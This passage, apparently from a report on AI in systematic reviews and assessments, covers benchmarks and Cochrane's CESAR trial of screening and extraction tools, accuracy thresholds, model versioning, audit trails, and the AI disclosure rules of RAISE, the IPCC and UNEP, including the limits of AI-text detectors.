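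Researchers tend to test tools on reviews with clear criteria and complete data, and they sometimes drop difficult records. LLMs that found nearly every study in some medical reviews found only about half in 24 software engineering reviews, so a good score on drug trials is weak evidence of how well a tool will handle a less clearly defined question.

Developers run many of the tests themselves. In *Loon Lens 1.0 Validation*, Janoudi, Uzun and three colleagues test a screening tool made by Loon, the company they all work for. Such a study can be sound, but the developer decides which reviews to use, when to stop refining the prompts and whether to publish a bad result. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng says one reason for a review team to reject a tool is that claims about its performance are based solely on developer-led studies.

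An average can hide bad cases. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a two-year programme in which LLMs screened 20,594 titles and abstracts from several reviews. Sensitivity ranged from 89 to 98 percent, meaning the LLMs missed 2 to 11 percent of relevant studies. A team starting a new review doesn't know where in that range its results will fall, so it needs to know the worst result at least as much as the mean.

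### SciLitBench

Most benchmarks cover a single step of a literature review. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) followed one real review, on automating literature reviews, from search to extraction, so they could test whether a model that does well at one stage also does well at the next. The search returned 42,981 records. They obtained 1,012 full texts, included 888 papers and annotated each in six fields. They then tested 22 open-weight LLMs.

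| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Abstract screening | 100% recall and 28% precision, from a vote among several models |
| Full-text screening | 100% recall and 91% precision |
| Extracting the publication year | 97% correct |
| Extracting the subject area | 0.70 overlap |
| Extracting the review stage that was automated | 0.61 overlap |
| Extracting the computational approach | 0.37 overlap |
| Extracting evaluation results | 30% of the annotated evidence found |
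| Extracting limitations | 25% of the annotated evidence found |

Overlap is the number of labels that the model and the researchers both chose, divided by the number that either chose. Some models were precise on the last two fields, but only because they extracted very little, so their output could look convincing while leaving out most of the evidence.

Both perfect recall figures look weaker on inspection. For abstracts, Zabaleta and Lin selected the winning vote on a test set with at most 52 relevant records. When they applied it to the other 40,981 records, it kept 1,767 relevant ones and rejected 36,816. They read 500 of the rejected records and found two relevant ones. Scaled up, that is about 147 missed papers and a recall of 92 percent, although with only two misses in the sample, true recall could plausibly be from 77 to 99 percent. The missed papers are also errors in the benchmark's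 answer key.

Of the 200 full texts labelled by hand, 172 were relevant, so a program that kept every paper would have scored about 0.97 on F2, a measure that combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight. The best model scored 0.98. It rejected only 27 of the remaining 812 papers and kept 57 that turned out to be ineligible.

Good performance at one stage only moderately predicted good performance at the next. The table shows five of the models, all given the same prompts.

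| Model | Abstract screening (F2) | Full-text screening (F2) | Year correct | Overlap on approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.98 | 97% | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.70 | 0.28 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 12% | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 97% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.92 | 88% | 0.27 |

When all 22 models are ranked by these scores, their ranking on abstract screening has a correlation of about 0.5 with their ranking on full-text screening, and about the same with their ranking on the overlap on approach. (A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.) The rankings differ partly because full papers are long, and models that could take in only a limited amount of text often failed to give a usable answer. Zabaleta and Lin also capped the input to gpt-oss 120B to fit their hardware, so its poor full-text score may understate what the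 model can do with a better set-up.

In another test, Llama 3.3 ran the whole sequence on 1,000 papers. Abstract screening found 97.6 percent of the relevant ones. Of the 33 papers that reached extraction, the model got every evaluated field right in only four. With so few papers, the true rate of fully correct extraction could be from about 3 to 28 percent. The measure is also harsh, because one wrong label out of many makes a paper count as a failure.

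The benchmark covers one review, and none of the 22 models is among the best available at the end of 2026. The researchers relabelled 250 records two to three months later, and 99.6 percent of the new labels matched the originals, but a second person might have applied the criteria differently. The advice to test each stage separately and to write out the criteria in the prompt probably carries over to newer models. Stating both the inclusion and the exclusion criteria raised the average F2 for abstracts by 29 percent, at no extra cost.

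### The CESAR trial

Cochrane's CESAR study avoids several faults of retrospective tests by running inside unfinished reviews, so no model can have trained on the answers. Another reason for the study, according to Tahmasebi and colleagues, is that the evidence on individual tools is scattered across small studies.

Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) modelled *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* on adaptive platform trials, which doctors used during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments at once. In these trials, all the treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop a weak treatment or add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the usual method, in which two trained people independently complete each step.

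Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a presentation from April 2026, gives the details:

- **Reviews:** 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, a convenience sample rather than a random one. Block randomisation decides which tool each update gets.
- **Tasks:** abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.
- **Arms:** people only, people with AI, and AI alone.
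- **Outcomes:** accuracy, time from the start of a task to verified output, ease of use, and how much the answers vary when the AI repeats a task ten times in one day.
- **Errors:** the researchers grade each one as major, moderate or inconsequential, and trace its effect on the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 applications. According to Cochrane, 18 passed an initial check that they were ready to use, affordable and suited to the three tasks. Advisers discussed the nine with the highest scores, removed two that lacked public evaluation studies and ranked the remaining seven. The five not chosen are on a reserve list. Cochrane excluded agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight. The selection relied on what developers had submitted,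 so it is not evidence that the two tools work best.

RTI International, a research institute where Gartlehner works, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner disclosed this and has no personal financial interest in either company. The stake still puts the lead investigator of a trial meant to be independent in an awkward position, and it is a good reason to keep the people who grade errors from knowing which tool made them.

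Each tool has to clear two boundaries on each measure. These are the figures that Flemyng published in June 2026:

| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is | Also drop it if even the optimistic end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction: sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
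| Extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2% |

The boundaries for ease of use are 57 and 75 on a standard 100-point questionnaire. The extraction figures had changed since April, when the boundaries for sensitivity were 90 and 98 percent and the stricter limit on major errors was 2.5 percent. Such changes are harmless before anyone has seen the results, but afterwards they could change whether a tool passes.

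Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results later that year. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

### What 15 reviews can show

Staying in the trial won't prove that a tool is good, because the second boundary is easier to pass when there is less data. Suppose a tool finds 63 of the 70 relevant studies across seven updates. Its recall is 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 81 to 95 percent. The upper end just reaches 95 percent, so the tool stays in. If it had found 630 of 700, the interval would end at 92 percent and the researchers would drop it.

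This is reasonable for deciding which tools deserve further testing. But to show that recall is at least 95 percent, the lower end of the interval must be at least 95 percent. A tool would have to find all 59 of 59 relevant studies, or 92 of 93. Seven updates might not supply that many, since an update may include only a handful of new studies.

Misses also cluster in certain reviews, so the number of reviews matters as much as the number of studies. If a tool fails badly on one review in 20, a set of seven reviews has a 70 percent chance of including no such failure, and a set of 15 has a 46 percent chance. Teams that volunteer for a study of AI may also be better than average at using it. The planned analysis is descriptive, which suits a sample of this size.

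CESAR will trace how the mistakes that AI tools actually make affect a review's findings and conclusions. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, calls it the first study that aims to quantify such effects, which is too strong because others had already simulated losses by removing studies from finished Cochrane reviews and recalculating the results. If none of CESAR's 15 conclusions changes, the true rate of changed conclusions could still be as high as 18 percent. Guideline developers said they would accept a 10 percent risk in exchange for a faster review, and ruling out a rate that high would take 29 reviews with no changed conclusions.

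Results from other live tests could be combined with CESAR's. *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* (Virendrakumar, Sharma Waddington and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test with the review software EPPI-Reviewer and Microsoft's Copilot during an update to a map of cataract research. Comparing the results will be much easier if the teams count errors in the same way.

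### How accurate is accurate enough?

One option is to require a tool to find at least as many relevant studies as a single human screener. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform, found that a single screener's recall was 87 percent, so that would be the minimum. This is sensible for a tool that replaces one of two screeners, but the tool needs higher recall if it tends to miss the same studies as the remaining screener.

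A tool that replaces both human reviewers should perform as well as a pair. But recall for human pairs was 82 percent in otto-SR's test and 98 percent in Elicit's figures, so developers who can choose the pair can pick one that is easy to match. CESAR's comparison is better because its human results come from the same updates as the tool's.

The third option is to accept any error that leaves the conclusion unchanged. This is closest to what readers care about, and people in the field seem to want it. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people and found support for AI as long as no error affects a review's findings or conclusions. But a team can't tell whether a missed study would have changed the conclusion until it has found the study. An error-prone tool can also pass by luck when the evidence is overwhelming. The criterion therefore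 works better for comparing tools across many reviews than for approving one in a particular review, where recall and major errors are more practical measures.

Respondents to the same survey typically expected recall of between 85 and 92.5 percent in AI-assisted screening and 95 percent accuracy in data extraction. CESAR's designers used the survey to set a lower and an upper boundary for screening. About three-quarters of respondents expected more than the lower boundary, and about a quarter expected more than the upper one. These expectations are not evidence of what level would be safe, and Flemyng notes that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant in context.

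Some of the boundaries may demand more than people achieve. In Gartlehner's earlier study of data extraction, people working alone found 86.5 percent of the reported data, and people who verified an LLM's answers found 89.4 percent. If CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way, both methods would fail its 92 percent boundary. A stricter standard for software can be justified because one tool may repeat an error in hundreds of reviews. But it would be odd to drop a tool for missing data if the people replacing it would miss more.

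Cochrane (2025) listed acceptable accuracy standards as a research task for its AI methods group. A year later, Flemyng wrote that there was still no agreement on what counts as good enough. Cochrane currently points review authors to the RAISE guidance. The March 2026 version sorts tools by task into five categories, from acceptable for use to not acceptable. For example, review authors may use search agents to get a sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. If they use any tool based on an LLM, they must either have people verify its output or validate the tool within their own review.

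### Models that change

A test result applies to one version of a tool. Providers update models, sometimes without changing the name, and withdraw old ones. Zabaleta and Lin give this as their reason for testing open-weight models. The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, its safety filters or the way the servers run it, and users may not be able to tell. The company that sells the review tool can also rewrite its prompts. Reviews take a mean of 67 weeks, so a model could easily be withdrawn before the review is finished.

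Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, and reducing the randomness in its output doesn't always prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews* (2025) warns of the problem in AI-written search strategies, and the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of studies on AI search tools, reports it in Elicit's searches.

The most reliable remedy is to freeze the model version. A team can download an open-weight model and store it with the prompts, settings and outputs, so that anyone can rerun the work years later. For a hosted model, the team can request a dated version if the provider offers one, and keep every output in case the provider retires it. However, a team that freezes its model also keeps that model's errors while better models appear. This hardly matters for a review that will end in a few months, but a team that updates its review for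 years will need to plan a change of model.

Repeat runs measure the remaining variation. CESAR's ten runs in one day will show how much answers vary by chance, but not how an update a month later changes them. In a live review, a team can also use repeat runs to find records with mixed verdicts and send them to a person. If a model keeps a borderline study 90 percent of the time, ten runs will give mixed verdicts about 65 percent of the time. Repeat runs won't catch a relevant study that the model wrongly rejects all ten times.

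Before it relies on a tool, a team should also pilot it on its own review. Testing extraction takes little work. If two people extract 20 items from each of 20 papers, they have 400 answers to compare with the tool's, and a 5 percent error rate would show up as about 20 errors. Screening is harder to test because relevant records are rare. If 1 percent are relevant, a random sample of 500 will contain only about five, too few to estimate recall well. A team updating an old review can also test the tool on studies from the previous version, but the model may have trained on that version, and the studies people found before may be easier to find than the ones they missed.

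The pilot should use the final prompt. As Cochrane points out, performance claims for a tool may not hold when authors have to write their own prompts, and a platform that does both screening and extraction needs a separate test for each. The team can save the pilot's labelled records, keep them off the internet and retest the tool on them whenever the model, prompt or software changes. Covidence's *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* promises that the company will keep monitoring its tools and publish updates if performance shifts, but a vendor's monitoring won't cover a team's own prompts and topic.

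When a team retests, it should compare the two versions record by record, because overall recall can stay at 95 percent even if the new version misses six studies that the old one found and finds six others that the old one missed. If the new version misses six and finds no others, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six random changes would all go in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). If the version changes halfway through screening, it is safest to rerun all the records with the new one, which costs little, and have a person read every record the versions disagree on.

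## Disclosure rules and audit trails

A review team that has tested its AI tools and checked their output still has to show outsiders what it did. The simplest way is to disclose which tools it used and for what. An audit trail goes further by recording each step in enough detail for someone else to trace a finding back to its sources. Readers can learn from a disclosure that mistakes are possible, but they usually need an audit trail to find them. Current rules for review teams and UN assessments mostly require disclosure.

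### Tracing one finding back to the search

Suppose a review concludes that a treatment "reduces the risk by about a fifth", based on the pooled risk ratio of 0.79 (0.66 to 0.94) in the earlier five-trial example. In the last trial, 40 of 400 treated people and 54 of 400 untreated people had the outcome. An LLM extracted these numbers but swapped the groups, and the person checking its work corrected the error.

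| Step | In the example | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Reduces the risk by about a fifth" | The result behind it, the certainty rating with reasons, any AI draft and the authors' edits |
| Pooled result | 0.79 (0.66 to 0.94) | The data file, the analysis code, the software version, and who chose the outcome and method |
| Extracted value | 40 of 400 and 54 of 400 | The LLM's original answer, the correction, and who made it and why |
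| Source passage | A table on page 6 | The page, a copy of the relevant cells, and which version of the paper the team used |
| Inclusion decision | Kept after full-text reading | The software's and the person's verdicts on each criterion, and how the team settled any disagreement |
| Search | 10,000 records from three databases | The exact search terms and dates, and the number of duplicates |

For each step that used AI, the record also needs the exact model version, the full prompt and settings, the model's unedited output and whatever a person changed.

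Without the correction, the review would have called the evidence inconclusive. An auditor who can see both versions of the numbers can check the correction against page 6 of the paper in a minute. If the team kept only the final numbers, the auditor can still compare them with the paper but can't tell whether anyone did so before publication.

The corrections also give a rough error rate for the tool. If people changed 50 of 1,000 values and those changes were right, the tool got at least 5 percent of them wrong. If they changed none, either the tool was unusually accurate or nobody checked the values.

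Recording the model version helps after publication too. If researchers later discover that one version of a model often misreads tables that continue onto a second page, a body that recorded versions could list the reviews that used that version and recheck only those.

Tracing a finding back to its sources can't reveal a missed study, because the trail leads only to the studies the team included. If the tool had rejected a sixth trial that pointed the other way, an auditor would find every link intact even though the conclusion was stated too confidently. The team also has to keep a list of the records it rejected, with reasons, so that someone who knows the field can look up a missing trial and see at what stage it was rejected.

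Cochrane reviews already list studies that the authors rejected after reading the full paper. But software rejects most records earlier, based on titles and abstracts, and reviews normally report only totals for that stage. The flow diagram in PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, includes the number of records that automation tools ruled out. A reader might learn that software rejected 6,000 records but couldn't tell which ones they were.

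### What review teams have to report

The main guidance for review teams is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), first published in 2025 by a group led by James Thomas, who also led the work on Cochrane's trial classifier. It contains recommendations for everyone involved, from review authors to publishers and funders, and guidance on building, evaluating and choosing tools.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI (which develops review methods for health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence backed RAISE in the joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for example about whether to include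 a study, what its results were or how certain the evidence is.

Without the word "suggests", authors could leave out any tool whose output a person approved. The experiments on automation bias show that a suggestion can influence the person who approves it.

Authors who use an AI tool should name it and its version, say when and for what they used it, explain why it was suitable, and describe its limitations and any interest they have in it. They should also share prompts and outputs where they can. "We used ChatGPT to assist with data extraction" would not meet this standard. A more useful disclosure would say that a named version of an LLM extracted outcomes from 63 papers, that one author checked every value against the paper and changed 41, and that the prompts and original outputs are in a public file.

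The organisations also want developers to publish how their tools work, how well they performed in evaluations and what their limitations are. They can't compel a company to do this, but they have some leverage because authors have to justify using a tool, which is difficult if the developer has published nothing about it.

The requirement to justify each tool could lead hundreds of teams to research the same products separately. The March 2026 revision of RAISE reduces this work by rating types of tool for each task. Authors still have to explain why a tool suits their own review.

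### Rules for authors of UN assessments

The IPCC's most detailed AI rules apply to its Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the first report of the current cycle. The leaders of the three Working Groups and their technical support units (the staff who help them run the assessment) wrote a guidance note for the report's authors. The IPCC briefing of February 2026 summarises the note's October 2025 version.

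Authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver. They may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising datasets if they document the use and verify the output. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table lists common uses by task, from brainstorming to writing code, and marks each as permitted, permitted with caution or prohibited. Each chapter team must submit a declaration of its AI use, and technical staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

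The table lists "text refinement" separately from the ban on writing, but refinement and writing can be hard to tell apart. An author who has an LLM shorten a paragraph is refining it, but if the LLM drops "in high-income countries", it has changed the finding.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was stricter with the seventh edition of its Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7). Its experts had to produce all text, research and graphics themselves and could not put AI-generated text into their manuscripts. According to the IPCC briefing, any other use of generative AI required UNEP's prior approval and disclosure in each publication.

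Prior approval lets UNEP stop a bad idea before its results spread through a chapter. Under the Cities rules, the technical staff may learn about a permitted but badly executed use only when the declaration arrives, and other authors may have built on it by then. Prior approval also leaves a record of what UNEP allowed and why.

However, UNEP drafted its guidance in 2023, when people mostly had to open a separate program to use generative AI. Now that search engines and word processors include it, an expert who followed the guidance literally would need permission to read the AI summary above search results. UNEP could avoid this by approving categories of low-risk use in advance, which would make its system similar to the IPCC's colour code.

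### Has the IPCC adopted wider rules?

The IPCC held a Workshop on Methods of Assessment in Reading, England, in February 2026, partly to recommend how AI could become part of its work. It held a second workshop in parallel, on Indigenous and other knowledge, under the same steering committee. *IPCC Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems*, the report on the second workshop by Skea, Pichs-Madruga and colleagues (2026), stresses that the workshop's results are recommendations that take effect only if author teams, technical staff, the elected scientific leadership or governments accept them.

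The AI workshop has limited authority. The leaders of the Cities report said beforehand that they planned to adopt its recommendations as far as possible, but their plan would not bind the three main reports.

As of early December 2026, the IPCC does not seem to have adopted binding AI rules for the whole Seventh Assessment Report. The obvious opportunity was the review of its general procedures, which it last revised substantially in 2010–2011, long before LLMs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that delegates at the March session in Bangkok first suggested small improvements, then called for a comprehensive review with no deadline, and finally postponed the matter to future sessions.

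The October session in Addis Ababa broke down over when to publish the three main reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that AI also came up there, so the panel may have taken smaller steps on it. When the session resumed online in December, the agenda covered only the work plan and the budget (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). Governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and deferred the timeline again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

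Meanwhile, authors are already drafting, and the author teams for the three main reports held their first joint meeting in December 2025. Author teams and technical staff currently choose their own methods within the general procedures, so one chapter's team could keep every prompt while another keeps none. The Working Groups could fix much of this themselves. Their leaders issued the Cities guidance without waiting for a panel-wide AI policy, and they could extend its declaration form to the main reports in the same way.

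### How the rules compare with a full audit trail

The table compares the three sets of rules with the elements of the audit trail. The IPCC briefing only outlines the Cities and GEO-7 rules, so an element marked "not mentioned" is missing from the briefing but may be in the actual forms.

| Element | RAISE and the joint statement | IPCC Cities report | GEO-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Review authors | Chapter authors | Contributing experts |
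| Who decides whether a use is acceptable | Authors, who must justify it | The guidance note, by colour | UNEP, in advance |
| Tool and purpose | Required | Declaration for each chapter | Disclosure in each publication |
| Model version | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Prompts and outputs | Shared where possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human verification | Required | Required | Required |
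| Record of each human change | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| List of every rejected record | Not required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last two rows show the biggest gap. A team could follow every reporting rule in the joint statement and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a person had corrected a value or why an abstract had disappeared.

A single declaration of AI use for a whole chapter is too coarse to trace individual findings. If one of 15 authors used an LLM to find papers on heatwaves and another used one to translate a report on housing, the declaration might list "literature search" and "translation". But a reader who doubts a sentence about heat deaths needs to know which search produced its sources. The team could solve this by adding section numbers to the declaration.

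The IPCC briefing also raises the question of how to make an audit trail transparent to non-experts, including policymakers. Few of them would read a file of prompts. Statements in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers already refer to the chapter sections that support them, and the IPCC could build on this practice. Readers could follow each reference to a short note on the evidence and any use of AI, and only auditors would need the full log.

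### How often authors disclose AI use

The best evidence on systematic reviews comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, which examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. About 5 percent explicitly reported using machine learning, mostly for screening. About 12 percent used software that offers machine-learning features, and roughly nine in ten of these reviews did not make clear whether the authors had used them.

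This doesn't mean that nine in ten authors were hiding their use of AI. Many screening programs can show records in an arbitrary order or rank them by predicted relevance, and a reviewer may not think of a sorted list as AI. The reviews also predate the joint statement, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring its effect but can't show whether authors comply with it.

Even authors who disclosed that they used screening software often left out what readers most needed to know, such as their rule for when to stop screening. The software's name is little help to readers who don't know how much of the list the team left unread.

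The evidence from research papers in general is more discouraging. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) found that 70 percent of journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. Estimated AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI.

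Nobody knows how many of the 75,000 should have disclosed AI use. If a tenth of them were required to, the compliance rate was about 1 percent. The rate is probably higher among systematic reviews, since their authors are used to describing methods in detail and Cochrane's editors check for it. But the study is good evidence that publishing a policy achieves little on its own.

### Enforcement and AI-text detectors

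Critics can fairly say that nothing happens to authors who ignore the rules. RAISE is voluntary, and the IPCC briefing mentions no penalty for a false declaration. IPCC authors are unpaid volunteers, so dismissing one mid-assessment would hurt the report.

Cochrane and its partners are in a stronger position because they can refuse to publish a review. They could also audit at random, for instance by picking ten findings from a submitted review and requiring the authors to produce the trail for each. If a fifth of the findings had no proper trail, a sample of ten would include at least one 89 percent of the time. An editor could do this in an afternoon, and authors who knew it might happen would have a reason to keep records.

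Checking submitted text for signs of AI is much less reliable. Suppose the technical staff run 1,000 passages, 50 of them AI-written, through a detector that flags 90 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones. It would flag 45 AI-written passages and 19 human-written ones, so about 30 percent of the flags would be wrong.

Detection errors may also fall disproportionately on people who aren't native English speakers. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but the IPCC recruits authors from around the world. Some of them will have used AI translation, which the Cities rules allow, and a detector can't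 distinguish a translated paragraph from one produced by prohibited AI use.

Detectors also miss the uses of LLMs that could do the most damage. An author can write every word and still rely on an LLM that overlooked half the relevant papers or mixed up two groups in a trial. The technical staff would do better to treat a flag only as a reason to talk to the author, and to spend most of their time looking up references and comparing a sample of numbers with the sources.

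### Closed models

A team that uses a commercial model can't inspect its training data and may not be able to run the same version again. The IPCC briefing asks how a finding from 2026 could remain reproducible in 2029 if the provider has changed the model by then. It also points out that people can log a model's inputs and outputs but can't fully explain how the model got from one to the other.

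If an LLM's answer and the source passage are on file, an auditor can check the answer years later, even if the model no longer exists. Auditors can check a human reviewer's work the same way, because the reviewer can point to the table a number came from even though they can't replay the decision. This works well for extraction and for screening against written criteria. It works less well when a model has ranked 50,000 papers by relevance, because no passage shows that a particular paper should be ranked 900th. For ranking, freezing an open-weight model is worth the extra effort because auditors can then rerun it.

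Some material can't be public. Copyright may prevent a team from sharing the full papers it gave to a model, and countries have different rules on storing data. The briefing also warns that someone could write papers designed to pass an AI screen, which would be easier if they had the prompt. Teams can address most of these problems by publishing short quotations with page numbers, giving auditors confidential access to the rest, and releasing prompts only after the search has closed.

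### The burden on authors

Keeping an audit trail takes little work if the software does it automatically. At a generous 10 kilobytes per record, the prompts and answers for 10,000 abstracts take up about 100 megabytes. People only have to add their reasons for overruling the tool. If they correct 50 of 1,000 values and spend 30 seconds explaining each one, that takes 25 minutes.

Keeping an audit trail is much harder for IPCC authors, who often find papers through colleagues, conferences and their own reading, and use whatever tools they have at home. A full trail for about 60,000 references would be unrealistic, and authors already have to answer every outside comment. A sensible start would be to require a trail only for findings that reach the Summary for Policymakers and depend on a step done by AI.

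### When bans encourage concealment

An author who breaks the Cities rules by having an LLM draft a paragraph has no incentive to disclose it, because doing so would mean admitting a violation. The temptation is greatest for authors who need much longer to write in English, because under a ban they must either accept a real disadvantage or tell a small lie. If they conceal the use, nobody knows which paragraphs need extra checking, so a ban could leave the report less safe than a permissive rule with honest disclosure.

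Nobody has measured how often IPCC authors use AI without declaring it. The technical staff could find out by running an anonymous survey after each draft and comparing the results with the declarations. If 40 percent of authors reported using AI for drafting and almost no chapter declared it, the ban would not be working.

There is still a good case for prohibiting some uses. The value that Buck and colleagues see in the IPCC's deliberations is a strong reason to keep AI from writing conclusions and confidence ratings. It is a weaker reason to ban help with wording, as long as the author wrote the argument and checks that the edit keeps its meaning.

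A narrower ban would also be easier to defend to authors, who could then declare language help without admitting to an offence. The IPCC could further encourage honesty by letting authors correct a declaration without penalty until the final draft, and penalising only those who knowingly leave something out.
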